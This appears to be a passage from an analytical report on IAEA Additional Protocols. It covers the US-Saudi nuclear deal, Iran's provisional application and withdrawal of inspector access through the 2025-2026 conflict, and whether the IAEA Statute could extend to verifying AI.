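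The dispute over whether the protocol is obligatory still matters in practice. If it were obligatory, Saudi Arabia would have been asking the United States to excuse it from a treaty duty. Because the protocol is optional, the United States could only offer Saudi Arabia something in return for accepting it.

### Conferences and other treaties

In the same 2010 document, the conference encouraged states without a protocol to conclude one as soon as possible. Twenty-one protocols took effect in 2010 and 2011, but the Board had approved all of them before the conference met, so the appeal did not prompt states to negotiate them. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document, for reasons that had little to do with inspections. At the July and August 2024 session to prepare for the 2026 conference, non-nuclear-weapon states voiced growing frustration at the lack of progress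 on disarmament, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. This is Brazil's argument, and it makes a stronger appeal for protocols harder to negotiate.

The IAEA's General Conference also usually adopts a safeguards resolution each year. In September 2026 it adopted none of its five traditional resolutions, according to the Russian mission, quoted in RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026). The safeguards resolution was probably one of the five.

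Other treaties have made the protocol mandatory. The treaty banning nuclear weapons from Central Asia required its five member states to have protocols in force within 18 months of its taking effect in March 2009. Four already had them, and Kyrgyzstan brought its own into force in November 2011, more than a year late.

According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires a state without nuclear weapons to keep its Additional Protocol, or something at least as strong, if it had one in force when the treaty took effect on 22 January 2021. A state that had none needs only a comprehensive safeguards agreement. No nuclear-armed state has joined, but one that did would have to accept safeguards able to show that it had no undeclared nuclear material, which would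 mean at least a comprehensive agreement and a full protocol.

The ban treaty therefore adds little for now. NPT members already can't drop their protocols, so its duty to keep one would matter only for a state that left the NPT but stayed in the ban treaty. The ban treaty and the Central Asian treaty mostly keep states in a protocol they had already accepted. Kyrgyzstan, for example, signed its protocol two years before the Central Asian treaty took effect.

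### Conditions on nuclear sales

Countries that sell nuclear technology have more to bargain with. In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that only states that had signed a protocol should be able to import equipment for civilian nuclear programmes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, never adopted such a broad rule. Its members decide by consensus, so Brazil or Argentina, which both belong, could block one.

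In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on a narrower condition for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The buyer should have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force or, "pending this", be applying suitable safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA, including a regional nuclear accounting arrangement approved by the IAEA Board. ABACC is such an arrangement, so Brazil and Argentina qualified without changing anything. The guidelines are non-binding, and countries rarely sell this technology to new buyers. Russia is building Egypt's first nuclear power plant, but the rule doesn't apply to that sale because it includes no enrichment or reprocessing technology.

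Bilateral deals have had a clearer effect. The United States can't export reactors or nuclear fuel to a country without a cooperation agreement, known as a 123 agreement after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that governs it. In its 2009 agreement, the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing and accepted the protocol, which it signed that April and brought into force in December 2010. Critics of later deals call these terms the gold standard. But the Emirates wanted its reactors quickly and had announced before the deal that it would accept a protocol, so American pressure may have mattered less than the label suggests.

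The United States has not always required an Additional Protocol in its nuclear cooperation agreements. Its agreements with Argentina and Brazil, concluded shortly after governments negotiated the model protocol, did not require one. India promised a protocol when it made its agreement, then wrote a very short one. In a defence law for 2020, Congress tried to make the condition firmer by requiring the president to send it a report justifying any new agreement with a country that has no protocol before making that agreement.

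### The American–Saudi arrangement

The United States and Saudi Arabia negotiated over nuclear trade for more than a decade, and the talks stalled repeatedly because the Saudis would not accept an Additional Protocol or give up enrichment. Saudi Arabia had long said it could turn to China or Russia, which set different conditions, according to The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia*. In November 2025 the Trump administration sent Congress the report that lets a president go ahead without a protocol, and in July 2026 ministers signed a 123 agreement that does not require one.

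They also signed a bilateral safeguards agreement that IAEA inspectors would carry out. At what it calls "covered sites", its rules on declarations, notice of visits and environmental sampling closely follow the protocol's.

The difference is that these rules cover only the sites where the two countries cooperate, and any enrichment, reprocessing or fuel-making under their agreement must take place there. Uranium mining by Saudi Arabia alone would apparently be exempt, as would a plant it built with another partner. If visits to a covered site left a question open, the two governments would consult the Agency about how to resolve it. The Arms Control Association reads this as giving inspectors no right to go anywhere else in the country.

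In Iraq in 1990, such an agreement would have opened all of Tuwaitha to inspectors, if Tuwaitha had been a covered site, but none of Tarmiya. It protects well against diversion from plants that the Americans help to build but does little about secret plants.

The deal may also allow uranium enrichment, but only after a two-year joint study and a written agreement between the two governments. A plant using American technology could then enrich uranium to 5 per cent, or up to 20 per cent after a further study. Before the text was public, Carlson understood that an unfavourable study would leave the Saudis free to enrich alone or with others after ten years. Two side letters, which the administration has classified, may settle whether that is correct.

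The suppliers' 2011 rule applies to enrichment, but the administration's unclassified assessment of the deal does not discuss it. The United States could argue that the bilateral agreement is one of the "appropriate safeguards agreements" that the rule accepts, since the Agency would carry it out and the Board would have to approve it. But the rule's words "pending this" assume that a protocol is on its way. If the other suppliers accepted the argument anyway, a clause written for Brazil and Argentina would be open to any buyer with a patron willing to negotiate a substitute.

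Defenders of the American nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia have a reasonable case. Saudi Arabia had refused a protocol for years, and without the deal it might have bought reactors elsewhere and accepted nothing beyond its comprehensive safeguards agreement. Rafael Grossi, the Agency's Director General, has called the inspection terms satisfactory, according to WPXI's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*. Republican senators who support the deal argue that the Agency will be able to monitor the programme closely.

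Dropping the condition mostly harms other negotiations. The Emirates' agreement promises them terms no less favourable than those the United States gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East, so they could ask to reopen their ban on enrichment. They couldn't use the same clause to drop their protocol. But countries that have not yet accepted a protocol now know that the United States dropped the condition for a buyer that held out.

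As of early December 2026, the U.S.-Saudi nuclear deal could enter into force after 14 December unless both houses of Congress voted to block it, and Trump could veto such a vote. He has also said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, although its text contains no such condition. The Congress elected in November, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, could still make the deal hard to carry out, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

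The IAEA's Board must also approve the safeguards agreement before any joint nuclear work starts. The Statute allows requests for such agreements. The Board would vote on inspection rules that borrow much of its own model but leave out the right to visit undeclared places.

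## Iran: a protocol applied twice and stopped twice

Iran signed an Additional Protocol on 18 December 2003 but has never ratified it. It has let inspectors use the protocol's powers for two periods, from December 2003 to February 2006 and from January 2016 to February 2021. Both times, it withdrew the powers during a dispute with Western governments, after its parliament had passed a law requiring it to do so.

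### The first period, 2003 to 2006

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Over the next year inspectors learned that Iran had hidden nuclear work for about 18 years, including enrichment tests and the separation of a small amount of plutonium. In October 2003, facing a possible report to the Security Council, Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment and sign the protocol. It agreed to apply the protocol at once, without waiting for parliament to ratify it.

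Iran sent its first declaration in May 2004. Inspectors could now ask to see places where Iran had declared no nuclear material, and they used cameras and seals to monitor the enrichment freeze. In June they visited Lavizan-Shian, a former research site in Tehran, and found that Iran had demolished the buildings and removed soil. Their samples showed no nuclear material, but the Agency warned that this would have made any that had been there hard to detect.

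The Agency made most progress on another question, the origin of highly enriched uranium particles that inspectors had found on Iranian centrifuge parts. By September 2005 the evidence mostly supported Iran's explanation that the parts were already contaminated when they arrived from abroad. The protocol contributed little to this progress, because the decisive help came from Pakistan, which let the Agency sample similar parts. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, had reported in November 2004 that the Agency could account for all the nuclear material Iran had declared but could not yet conclude that Iran had no undeclared material.

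In November 2005 the Iranian parliament voted to require the government to stop its voluntary cooperation if the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. The Board voted to do so on 4 February 2006. Two days later Iran told the Agency that it would no longer apply the protocol, and asked the Agency to remove the cameras and seals that the safeguards agreement did not require.

Inspectors could still measure the uranium at Natanz, but they could no longer monitor centrifuge production. In May 2007 the Agency reported that its knowledge of parts of the programme had deteriorated. In September 2009 Iran admitted that it was building a second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. The protocol alone might not have exposed Fordow, since inspectors would have needed a reason to ask about that mountain. But if they had kept visiting the centrifuge workshops, they would have had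 a better chance of noticing that Iran was making more centrifuges than Natanz needed.

### The second period, 2016 to 2021

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its enrichment in return for sanctions relief. It began applying the protocol provisionally on 16 January 2016 and agreed to seek ratification by October 2023. It also let the Agency monitor centrifuge production and uranium ore more closely than the protocol requires.

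The Agency used its new access heavily. In March 2018 Yukiya Amano told the Board that inspectors had made more than 60 complementary access visits in Iran and entered more than 190 buildings since the deal took effect. They were spending 3,000 days a year in the country and had attached about 2,000 seals to material and equipment. The Agency's surveillance cameras in Iran took hundreds of thousands of images a day, about half of its worldwide total. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of applying the protocol and verifying the deal at €10.4 million a year, of which voluntary contributions covered €4.6 million.

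The visits also produced evidence against Iran. In February 2019 inspectors took samples at Turquzabad, an undeclared warehouse area in Tehran, and found traces of processed uranium. In January 2020 the Agency asked to visit two more undeclared places. The protocol normally requires only 24 hours' notice, but Iran refused for seven months, until an agreement on 26 August. Crisis Group, which researches conflicts, recorded that inspectors then sampled one of the sites under the protocol and arranged to visit the other. Samples from both contained uranium.

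President Trump took the United States out of the nuclear deal in 2018 and restored sanctions. In December 2020, days after the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the Iranian parliament passed a law that gave other governments two months to lift the main sanctions. They did not, and Iran stopped applying the protocol on 23 February 2021.

Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, negotiated a stopgap under which the cameras would keep running, but Iran would hold the recordings and hand them over only if the sanctions ended. Iran never handed them over. In June 2022, after the Board criticised it over the uranium traces, Iran removed 27 cameras, leaving about 40.

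The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, which Grossi sent to the Board in June 2026, shows that the losses were lasting. Since February 2021, Iran has sent no updated declarations under the protocol, and inspectors have made no complementary access visits. They also have not entered the workshops where Iran makes, assembles and tests centrifuges, so the Agency does not know how many centrifuges Iran has. Reinstalling the cameras would not fix this, because new footage cannot show several years of past production.

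After Iran stopped applying the protocol, the Agency kept questioning it under the safeguards agreement about the samples collected while the protocol was in use. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of that agreement for failing to cooperate over undeclared material at several sites. But the Agency could no longer use the protocol to visit other places that might have helped explain the traces.

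### Voluntary, provisional and binding application

The legal forms differ in what a state owes and how it can stop.

| How the state applies the protocol | What it owes | How it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntarily | Nothing in law beyond its existing agreements | It simply stops |
| Provisionally, after a declaration under Article 17 | The protocol's duties, while provisional application lasts | It gives notice that it does not intend to become a party |
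| With the protocol in force | The protocol's duties, for as long as its safeguards agreement lasts | It withdraws from the NPT on three months' notice |

The table simplifies Iran's case. Iran called its first period of applying the protocol voluntary, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Iran and the Additional Protocol* (2015) says only that Iran "implemented" a protocol it had not ratified. The IAEA now describes the same period as provisional. The second period was formally provisional, but when Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021, it again called the measures voluntary. It did not declare that it would never ratify, so a lawyer could argue on a strict reading that Iran had suspended its duties without properly ending them.

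The Agency does not press that argument. In its June 2026 report, it says Iran is violating its safeguards agreement by ignoring the 1992 rule on early design information for new plants, which Iran dropped on the same day as the protocol. On the protocol, the Agency cites only Security Council and Board resolutions that call on Iran to apply and ratify it. In practice, then, provisional application was about as easy to end as a voluntary promise.

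Withdrawing from a protocol that is in force is much harder, but a state can do it by leaving the underlying treaty, the NPT. Article X lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain these events in its notice to the other parties and the Security Council, but it does not need their approval.

North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the treaty and not reversed it. It first announced its withdrawal in 1993, but suspended it one day before it was due to take effect. In December 2002 it expelled the Agency's inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, claiming that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until North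 Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. North Korea had never signed an Additional Protocol, but if it had brought one into force, it would have claimed that the protocol ended along with the safeguards agreement.

Some Iranian politicians have considered doing the same. In November 2025, after the Board criticised Iran again, a member of parliament's national security committee said that withdrawal from the NPT was "on the table", according to Iran International's *IAEA wants full reengagement with Iran, chief says* (2025). Iran had not withdrawn a year later.

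### From the strikes of 2025 to the war of 2026

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board found Iran in breach, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The Agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 25 June Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the Agency, and the president signed the law a week later. Grossi replied that a domestic decision could not change Iran's obligations under the NPT, as UN News (2025) reported.

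In September Grossi and Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared plants. By 19 November, according to the IAEA (2025), inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the June attacks had spared. The next day the Board demanded information about the enriched uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

Early in 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The Agency asked to check the stock, and Iran refused. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, hitting some nuclear sites, and the Agency once more stopped inspecting.

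Grossi was advising on verification at talks between the two governments in Geneva two days before the attack. In April he warned that an agreement to end the war would be "an illusion of an agreement" without inspectors (Fisayo-Bambi, 2026, *UN nuclear chief urges checks of Iran's programme*).

On 17 June 2026 President Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum in which they declared the war over and set an extendable 60-day period for reaching a final agreement. Sio (2026), in *Iran releases 14-point draft agreement outlining US deal*, reproduced the version that Iran published. In its eighth clause, Iran reaffirmed that it would not produce or acquire nuclear weapons, and the two sides agreed that the enriched uranium would at least be diluted on site under IAEA supervision. They left the future of enrichment to the final agreement. Grossi welcomed the recognition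 of the Agency's role but said that the parties still had to work out the concrete steps (Johnson, *US-Iran deal*).

They did not reach that stage. Iran's ambassador to the Agency, Najafi (2026), said in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that the United States broke the memorandum after three weeks by resuming its attacks and later restored its naval blockade. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto action in the Council.

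### The inspection terms in late 2026

Only the 1974 safeguards agreement still gives inspectors rights in Iran. The Cairo procedures are void, Iran does not apply the protocol, and the two governments have not turned the memorandum into a final agreement. Trump has described the war as effectively over militarily. But according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, Iran told the Agency in November that inspections could not return to normal while Trump was threatening further attacks.

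In the last quarter inspectors visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in September. It accounts for three of the 22 nuclear facilities Iran has declared. Iran has also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, but the Agency doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

The worst gap concerns Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent when the bombing began in 2025, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The Agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, but inspectors have not checked it for a year and a half. The Agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

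Iran says it has not suspended the safeguards agreement but cannot carry it out. Najafi cited Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention, which deal with treaty duties that have become impossible to perform and with fundamental changes of circumstances. Some of this is persuasive, because a government can't show inspectors a hall buried under rubble, and the Agency itself withdrew its staff for their safety.

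But the argument doesn't cover everything Iran has withheld. The Agency confirmed that the 2025 attacks had left 13 declared facilities untouched. Iran also owes written reports on its nuclear material, and it could report what it knows without letting inspectors in. It let inspectors into Bushehr in June and September 2026, even though an attack that spring had damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Iran's parliament had also voted to suspend cooperation, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Iran wanted to cooperate but could not.

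In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), France, Germany, Britain and the United States told the Board that no safety reason prevented the Agency's return and that no circumstances allowed Iran to suspend the agreement. They have the better case on the legal point, but the United States had bombed places they wanted inspected, which made it easier for Iran to refuse.

### Did the opt-in form fail?

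Iran's record seems to weaken the case for access that depends on consent. A government under suspicion accepted strong inspection powers, used them as a bargaining chip and withdrew them when it objected to other governments' actions. Inspectors lost access to centrifuge workshops just as Iran was expanding its enrichment. The Agency could appeal only to resolutions that Iran ignored.

But Iran never ratified its protocol, the step that makes an opt-in protocol hard to leave. Ratification would have tied the extra access to Iran's NPT membership, which it has kept through two wars and the return of UN sanctions. Iran's record is therefore good evidence against relying on provisional application, but much weaker evidence against protocols in force.

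The other explanation is that politics would have ended any form of access. Events since June 2025 support this, because Iran has shut inspectors out of places they have a right to visit under its safeguards agreement, which has been fully in force for half a century. North Korea went further and renounced the treaty. Iran's decision to drop the design information rule, which the Agency regards as binding, also supports this explanation.

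Iran's conduct between these crises is harder to explain by politics alone. After it stopped applying the protocol in 2006, inspectors kept visiting its declared enrichment plants for ten years, through several rounds of sanctions. After it stopped again in 2021, they continued for more than four years while Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent. Inspectors had themselves verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of this uranium in the Agency's estimate. In these disputes, Iran withdrew the optional access but left most of the binding access in place until other countries bombed its nuclear plants.

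So legal form probably mattered in a diplomatic dispute but made very little difference in a war. This is uncertain because Iran had other reasons to keep the older inspections. They showed the world how much uranium it was enriching, which helped it press for sanctions relief, and ending them might have invited an attack. Iran might also have broken a ratified protocol, because it would have exposed more than Iran wanted to show.

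The 2015 deal also left the protocol unratified. It paired Iran's ratification with a later American effort to end sanctions permanently through legislation, and both were due by October 2023. Until then, Iran could stop applying the protocol and an American president could restore the sanctions. Trump restored them before Iran stopped applying the protocol. Carlson also argues that by asking so little of Saudi Arabia in 2026, the United States weakened the case for Iran to accept stricter inspections.

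After the Board's vote in September, Pezeshkian said Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran is now bargaining over inspections it is already obliged to accept, much as it once bargained over the protocol.

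## Whether the IAEA's legal mandate could stretch to AI

Governments could add the Additional Protocol to the safeguards system without amending a treaty because the Agency's Statute already covered the subject and the Board of Governors had the authority to approve protocols. Most countries also had a safeguards agreement in force that a protocol could attach to, and any state that wanted a protocol could consent to one. The dispute with Iran has mostly been about consent. For AI, the first difficulty is whether the Statute covers the subject.

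Most people who call for an "IAEA for AI" avoid this difficulty because they want a new organisation modelled on the Agency. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes proposals for a body that would monitor advanced chips and check that their owners use them safely, much as the Agency monitors uranium. If the Agency could lawfully take on this task itself, governments would not have to negotiate a new organisation's budget, inspectors and voting rules.

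### The four conditions applied to AI

Article II of the IAEA Statute gives the Agency the objective to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". Under Article III.A.5, a state can ask for safeguards on "any of that State's activities in the field of atomic energy". A government's request for the Agency to check how its companies train AI models would fall outside that field.

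In 1997 governments used the Additional Protocol to give the Agency better means of doing its existing job, but they did not loosen this link. The Protocol lets inspectors ask to visit workshops that have never held uranium, but only because those workshops make things like centrifuge parts, and only to check whether a state has declared all its nuclear work.

AI also lacks a base agreement, since no treaty gives an inspectorate rights over AI development that a protocol could extend. A government could try to attach an AI protocol to its nuclear safeguards agreement, but little in that agreement would help. Its accounting rules cover uranium and plutonium, and its stated purpose is exclusively to verify that nuclear material does not go into weapons. It contains nothing an arbitrator could apply to a dispute over access to a data centre.

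The Board could approve an AI protocol by simple majority, as it does nuclear protocols, but Article VI allows it to carry out the Agency's functions only "in accordance with this Statute". The Board would also be an odd body to decide the matter, since the Statute reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and a country could lead the world in AI without having a claim to one of them.

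Consent is formally the easiest condition to meet. Article 8 of the Additional Protocol lets a state offer inspectors access to places the protocol doesn't cover, or ask them to verify something at a particular location, and the Agency must make every reasonable effort to act on such a request. A government could use this article to invite inspectors into a data centre. But they would still be working under a nuclear protocol, so they could report whether they had found signs of nuclear material and could not certify how a model was trained.

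The 1997 protocol also had the support of the Agency's staff, who wrote the proposals and early drafts. The current Director General, Rafael Grossi, is unlikely to give an AI protocol the same support. In July 2026 he told RIA Novosti that he was against global control of AI.

### Where nuclear work and AI overlap

If a state research institute trained an AI system to design better gas centrifuges, the Additional Protocol would cover the work, although the older safeguards agreement would not because no uranium is involved. The protocol's definition of fuel-cycle research, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, includes work "specifically related to any process or system development aspect" of enrichment. This applies whether engineers or software do the designing. The government would have to declare where the work takes place and describe it in general terms. If a private company did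 the same work without government involvement, the government would only have to make every reasonable effort to report it.

The word "specifically" in the definition excludes most AI. A general-purpose model may have learned a lot about centrifuges, but its developer did not train it for enrichment. If an enrichment company then trained the model further on its own test results, only that further training would fit the definition, even though the original training cost far more and produced most of the model's abilities.

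Inspectors would also have poor tools for the visit, because taking samples and reading shipping records would not show what the AI system can do. The Board can approve new techniques, though, so it could in principle let inspectors examine software. That is probably the strongest power over AI the Agency could acquire without a new legal text, and inspectors could use it only to check nuclear declarations.

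Exports would be another gap. The Board can add to Annex II's list of exports, but the list covers equipment and material, and a file containing a trained model is hard to describe as either. The institute could send its centrifuge-design model abroad without the government having to report an export.

An AI system that runs a reactor is an easier case, because the reactor is under safeguards whoever or whatever operates it. Inspectors use the plant's operating records to estimate how much plutonium it has produced. If software keeps those records, inspectors have good reason to ask how it does so and whether anyone could alter the records. Safeguards do not cover whether the software might cause an accident.

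The Agency can take up that question under its separate safety function. Article III.A.6 allows it to write standards for protecting health and property, and to apply them to a state's nuclear activities if the state asks. It could publish a standard for AI in reactor control rooms and review a plant against it on request. Grossi argued in June 2026 that nobody has confidence in a nuclear power plant without the Agency's peer reviews and safety checks, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA chief highlights verification role in potential US-Iran nuclear deal*. In such a review, the Agency would assess an AI system's behaviour as well as look for uranium. But a government could decline the review, and the standard would not cover AI outside nuclear plants.

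The protocol would cover only some of the research behind such a system. A government that funds the development of a reactor controller must declare it as reactor research. But the protocol excludes research on "improved maintenance", which would probably exempt work on an AI system that predicts when a pump will fail.

The Agency's powers over a data centre that takes its electricity from a reactor depend on whether it stands inside the nuclear site's boundary, which the government draws. If it does, the government has to describe the building and its use, and inspectors already at the reactor could ask to see it at two hours' notice, without needing any grounds for suspicion. If it stands outside, the government could still have to answer questions about it, because the Agency may ask about nearby places that it thinks might be "functionally related to the activities of that site". A building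 that consumes most of a reactor's output arguably fits that description.

Inspectors admitted because of the building's electricity supply would check that it contained no undeclared nuclear material or activities, but they would have no right to ask what the computers were doing. The owner could ask for managed access and cover the screens and equipment labels. An inspector might notice how many racks of servers there were, but the Agency could not simply pass the number to an AI regulator, because it has to protect commercial secrets that its staff learn on the job.

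Training a general-purpose model with no nuclear connection is outside the Agency's powers. Even if a question about the nuclear declaration took inspectors to the developer's premises, they would have to start by taking environmental samples, and they would learn nothing about the model by testing a server for traces of uranium.

### Two loopholes in the Statute

Lawyers arguing for a wider mandate could start with another phrase in Article III.A.5, which lets the Agency apply safeguards "at the request of the parties, to any bilateral or multilateral arrangement". The words "in the field of atomic energy" come after a later clause about a single state's activities. If they qualify only that clause, two governments could jointly request safeguards on an arrangement about any subject.

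If the United States sold AI chips to another country on condition that nobody used them for military purposes, and both governments asked the IAEA to verify this, the sale would seem to fit the Agency's older safeguards model, INFCIRC/66. That model covers arrangements under which "materials, services, equipment, facilities or information are supplied or otherwise transferred", and chips are equipment.

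The rest of the text makes this reading hard to defend. INFCIRC/66 describes the whole system as one for activities in the field of the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The Agency also will not take over checks under an outside arrangement unless the principles and procedures essentially match its own. Article XII of the Statute, which lists inspectors' rights under such arrangements, deals with reactors, reprocessing and accounting for fissionable material. The drafters cannot have meant the broad reading, because it would also let any two governments ask the Agency to police a fishing agreement.

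The definition of "source material" in Article XX lists uranium and thorium, then adds "such other material as the Board of Governors shall from time to time determine". Taken literally, this would let the Board vote to treat AI chips as source material, but a court would read it as limited to raw materials for nuclear fuel, like the other items on the list. Even if the vote stood, a state with a comprehensive agreement or an Additional Protocol would have to accept the addition before it applied there.

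### Implied powers and the limits of an agency

An international organisation can have powers that its founding treaty doesn't mention. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). In 1948, after attacks on its staff, the UN asked the Court whether it could claim compensation from a state responsible. The UN Charter didn't mention such claims.

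The Court reasoned that the UN had to send people on dangerous missions, and that they could not work independently if they had to rely on their own governments for protection. It also thought that the UN could not do its work if more than fifty foreign ministries had to act together on each claim. It concluded that the UN had, "by necessary implication", the powers "essential to the performance of its duties", including the power to claim compensation for its staff.

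The Agency could use this reasoning for some AI systems. A secret enrichment programme now leaves traces because it needs specialists, workshops and years of testing. If an AI system let a small team skip much of that work, inspectors might miss the programme unless they could ask who had such systems. Asking would then be essential to the Agency's existing duty to check that a state has declared all its nuclear material. The argument is strongest for an AI system that designs centrifuges and gets weaker as the system becomes more general.

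Even where the argument works, it would only allow the Agency to accept the task, and would not oblige any state to answer its questions. In 1995 the Agency's members insisted on new consent before inspectors could visit factories that made centrifuge parts, which were much closer to the Agency's traditional work than a software laboratory is.

The International Court of Justice set the limit on implied powers in *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) had asked whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The Court found by eleven votes to three that it could not answer, because it could give the WHO an opinion only on questions within the scope of the organisation's activities.

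The Court accepted that the WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons. But doctors would treat the wounded the same way whether or not the attack was lawful, so the question of legality had no "sufficient connection" with the WHO's work. The Court explained that organisations, unlike states, have no general competence. Under this "principle of speciality", they have the powers that states have given them for particular common purposes and whatever those powers necessarily imply.

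The WHO's members also argued that the only real treatment for the effects of nuclear war was to prevent it. The Court replied that the WHO could take only preventive measures that fell within its functions. If an agency could take up any question that might affect its goals, there would be little point in giving agencies separate fields.

The argument that the Agency should verify AI rules because AI might make nuclear war more likely is much the same as the WHO's. It may be a good reason for governments to regulate AI, but it doesn't make AI the Agency's field. The Court's reasoning does help the Agency where AI and nuclear matters overlap. If the WHO may deal with the health effects of any weapon, the Agency may look into the nuclear effects of any technology, including AI.

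The Agency could argue that its position differs somewhat from the WHO's. Part of the Court's reasoning was that disarmament belongs to the UN and not to its specialised agencies, such as the WHO. The IAEA is not formally a specialised agency. It reports directly to the Security Council when necessary, and Article III.B.1 of its Statute requires it to act in line with UN policies on safeguarded worldwide disarmament. If the UN adopted a policy of controlling military AI, the Agency would have a better claim to help than the WHO would. But Article III.B.1 governs how the Agency carries out its functions and does not add new ones, and the principle of speciality applies to the IAEA as it does to every international organisation.

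### What could change the answer

In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice also looked at the WHO's practice, because the way members apply a treaty can establish their agreement on its meaning. It found no practice of dealing with the legality of nuclear weapons. The resolution requesting the opinion did not establish one, because it was a single resolution, adopted "not without opposition".

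The IAEA's members have accepted some broad readings of its field. During the coronavirus pandemic, the Agency sent testing equipment to more than 100 countries and justified this by calling the test a nuclear-derived technique. Hardly anyone objected, because the recipient countries wanted the equipment. If members took on AI for years with as little opposition, the practice might eventually settle the legal question. But that would take near-consensus, because a narrow majority on the Board would produce the kind of contested vote that the Court discounted.

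A majority could still try to extend the mandate to AI. The International Court of Justice held in 1962 that when the UN acts for one of its stated purposes, it is presumed to have stayed within its powers. The Board would probably claim the same presumption. A government that disagreed, perhaps because it did not want to help pay for AI inspections, could take the dispute to the Court under Article XVII of the IAEA Statute.

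The same article allows the Board or the General Conference to ask the Court for advice first, if the UN General Assembly authorises it. The question has to arise "within the scope of the Agency's activities", the test that the WHO's request failed in 1996. A question about whether the Statute permits AI verification would be more likely to pass, since the Court has said that organisations may particularly need its advice on interpreting their own constitutions. An opinion would take time, and if the Court followed its 1996 reasoning, it would probably find that the Statute does not permit verification of general-purpose AI.

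### Tasks from outside agreements

Governments could instead write a separate AI treaty and name the Agency as its inspector. Most of the Agency's inspection work comes from outside agreements. The most important is the NPT, a separate treaty that some IAEA members never joined. Its drafters could assign inspections to the Agency without changing the Statute, because Article III.A.5 already covered safeguards on nuclear activities at a state's request.

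The 2015 deal between Iran and six other governments worked similarly. The Agency was not a party to it, but the Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 and asked the Director General to verify Iran's nuclear commitments. In August 2015 the Board authorised him to do so, provided that funds were available.

In the deal, Iran promised not to design or use computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices. This promise came closer to AI than anything else the Agency has had to verify, because it concerned software and Iran could have broken it without touching any uranium. But the deal did not say how inspectors would check it. In 2017 Yukiya Amano, then Director General, said that the Agency had limited tools for verifying this part and asked the parties for clarification. Russia argued that the Agency had no authority over it. Governments could certainly dispute the Agency's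 authority over software in general if they could dispute it even for software used to design bombs.

The Security Council can also assign tasks to the Agency directly. Its 1991 resolution on Iraq covered several kinds of weapon but gave the Agency only the nuclear part. The new Special Commission was made responsible for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The Council could have imposed almost any arrangement on Iraq at the time, and it still limited the Agency to nuclear work.

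The UN Security Council could oblige states to admit inspectors to their data centres if no permanent member vetoed the resolution. But the Council cannot amend the IAEA's Statute, so IAEA member states would still have to decide whether the Agency should carry out the inspections.

In July 2007 the Agency's Board approved an ad hoc arrangement to monitor the shutdown of North Korea's plants at Yongbyon, more than four years after North Korea had announced that it was leaving the NPT. The case suggests that the Agency can do without a working safeguards agreement if the state invites it and the Board agrees. The base agreement is therefore the easiest of the four conditions to replace. But the plants at Yongbyon were nuclear, so the case does not show that the Agency could monitor AI in the same way.

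The Trilateral Initiative would have stretched the mandate further, from checking civilian material to checking material from the weapons of nuclear powers. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the Agency worked out how inspectors could verify plutonium from dismantled warheads without learning how the warheads were built. They developed equipment that would measure the plutonium behind a screen and show inspectors only whether it had passed the test. They also drafted a model agreement, but neither country ever concluded one with the Agency. The initiative would have been a big change of purpose, although inspectors would still have been checking plutonium.

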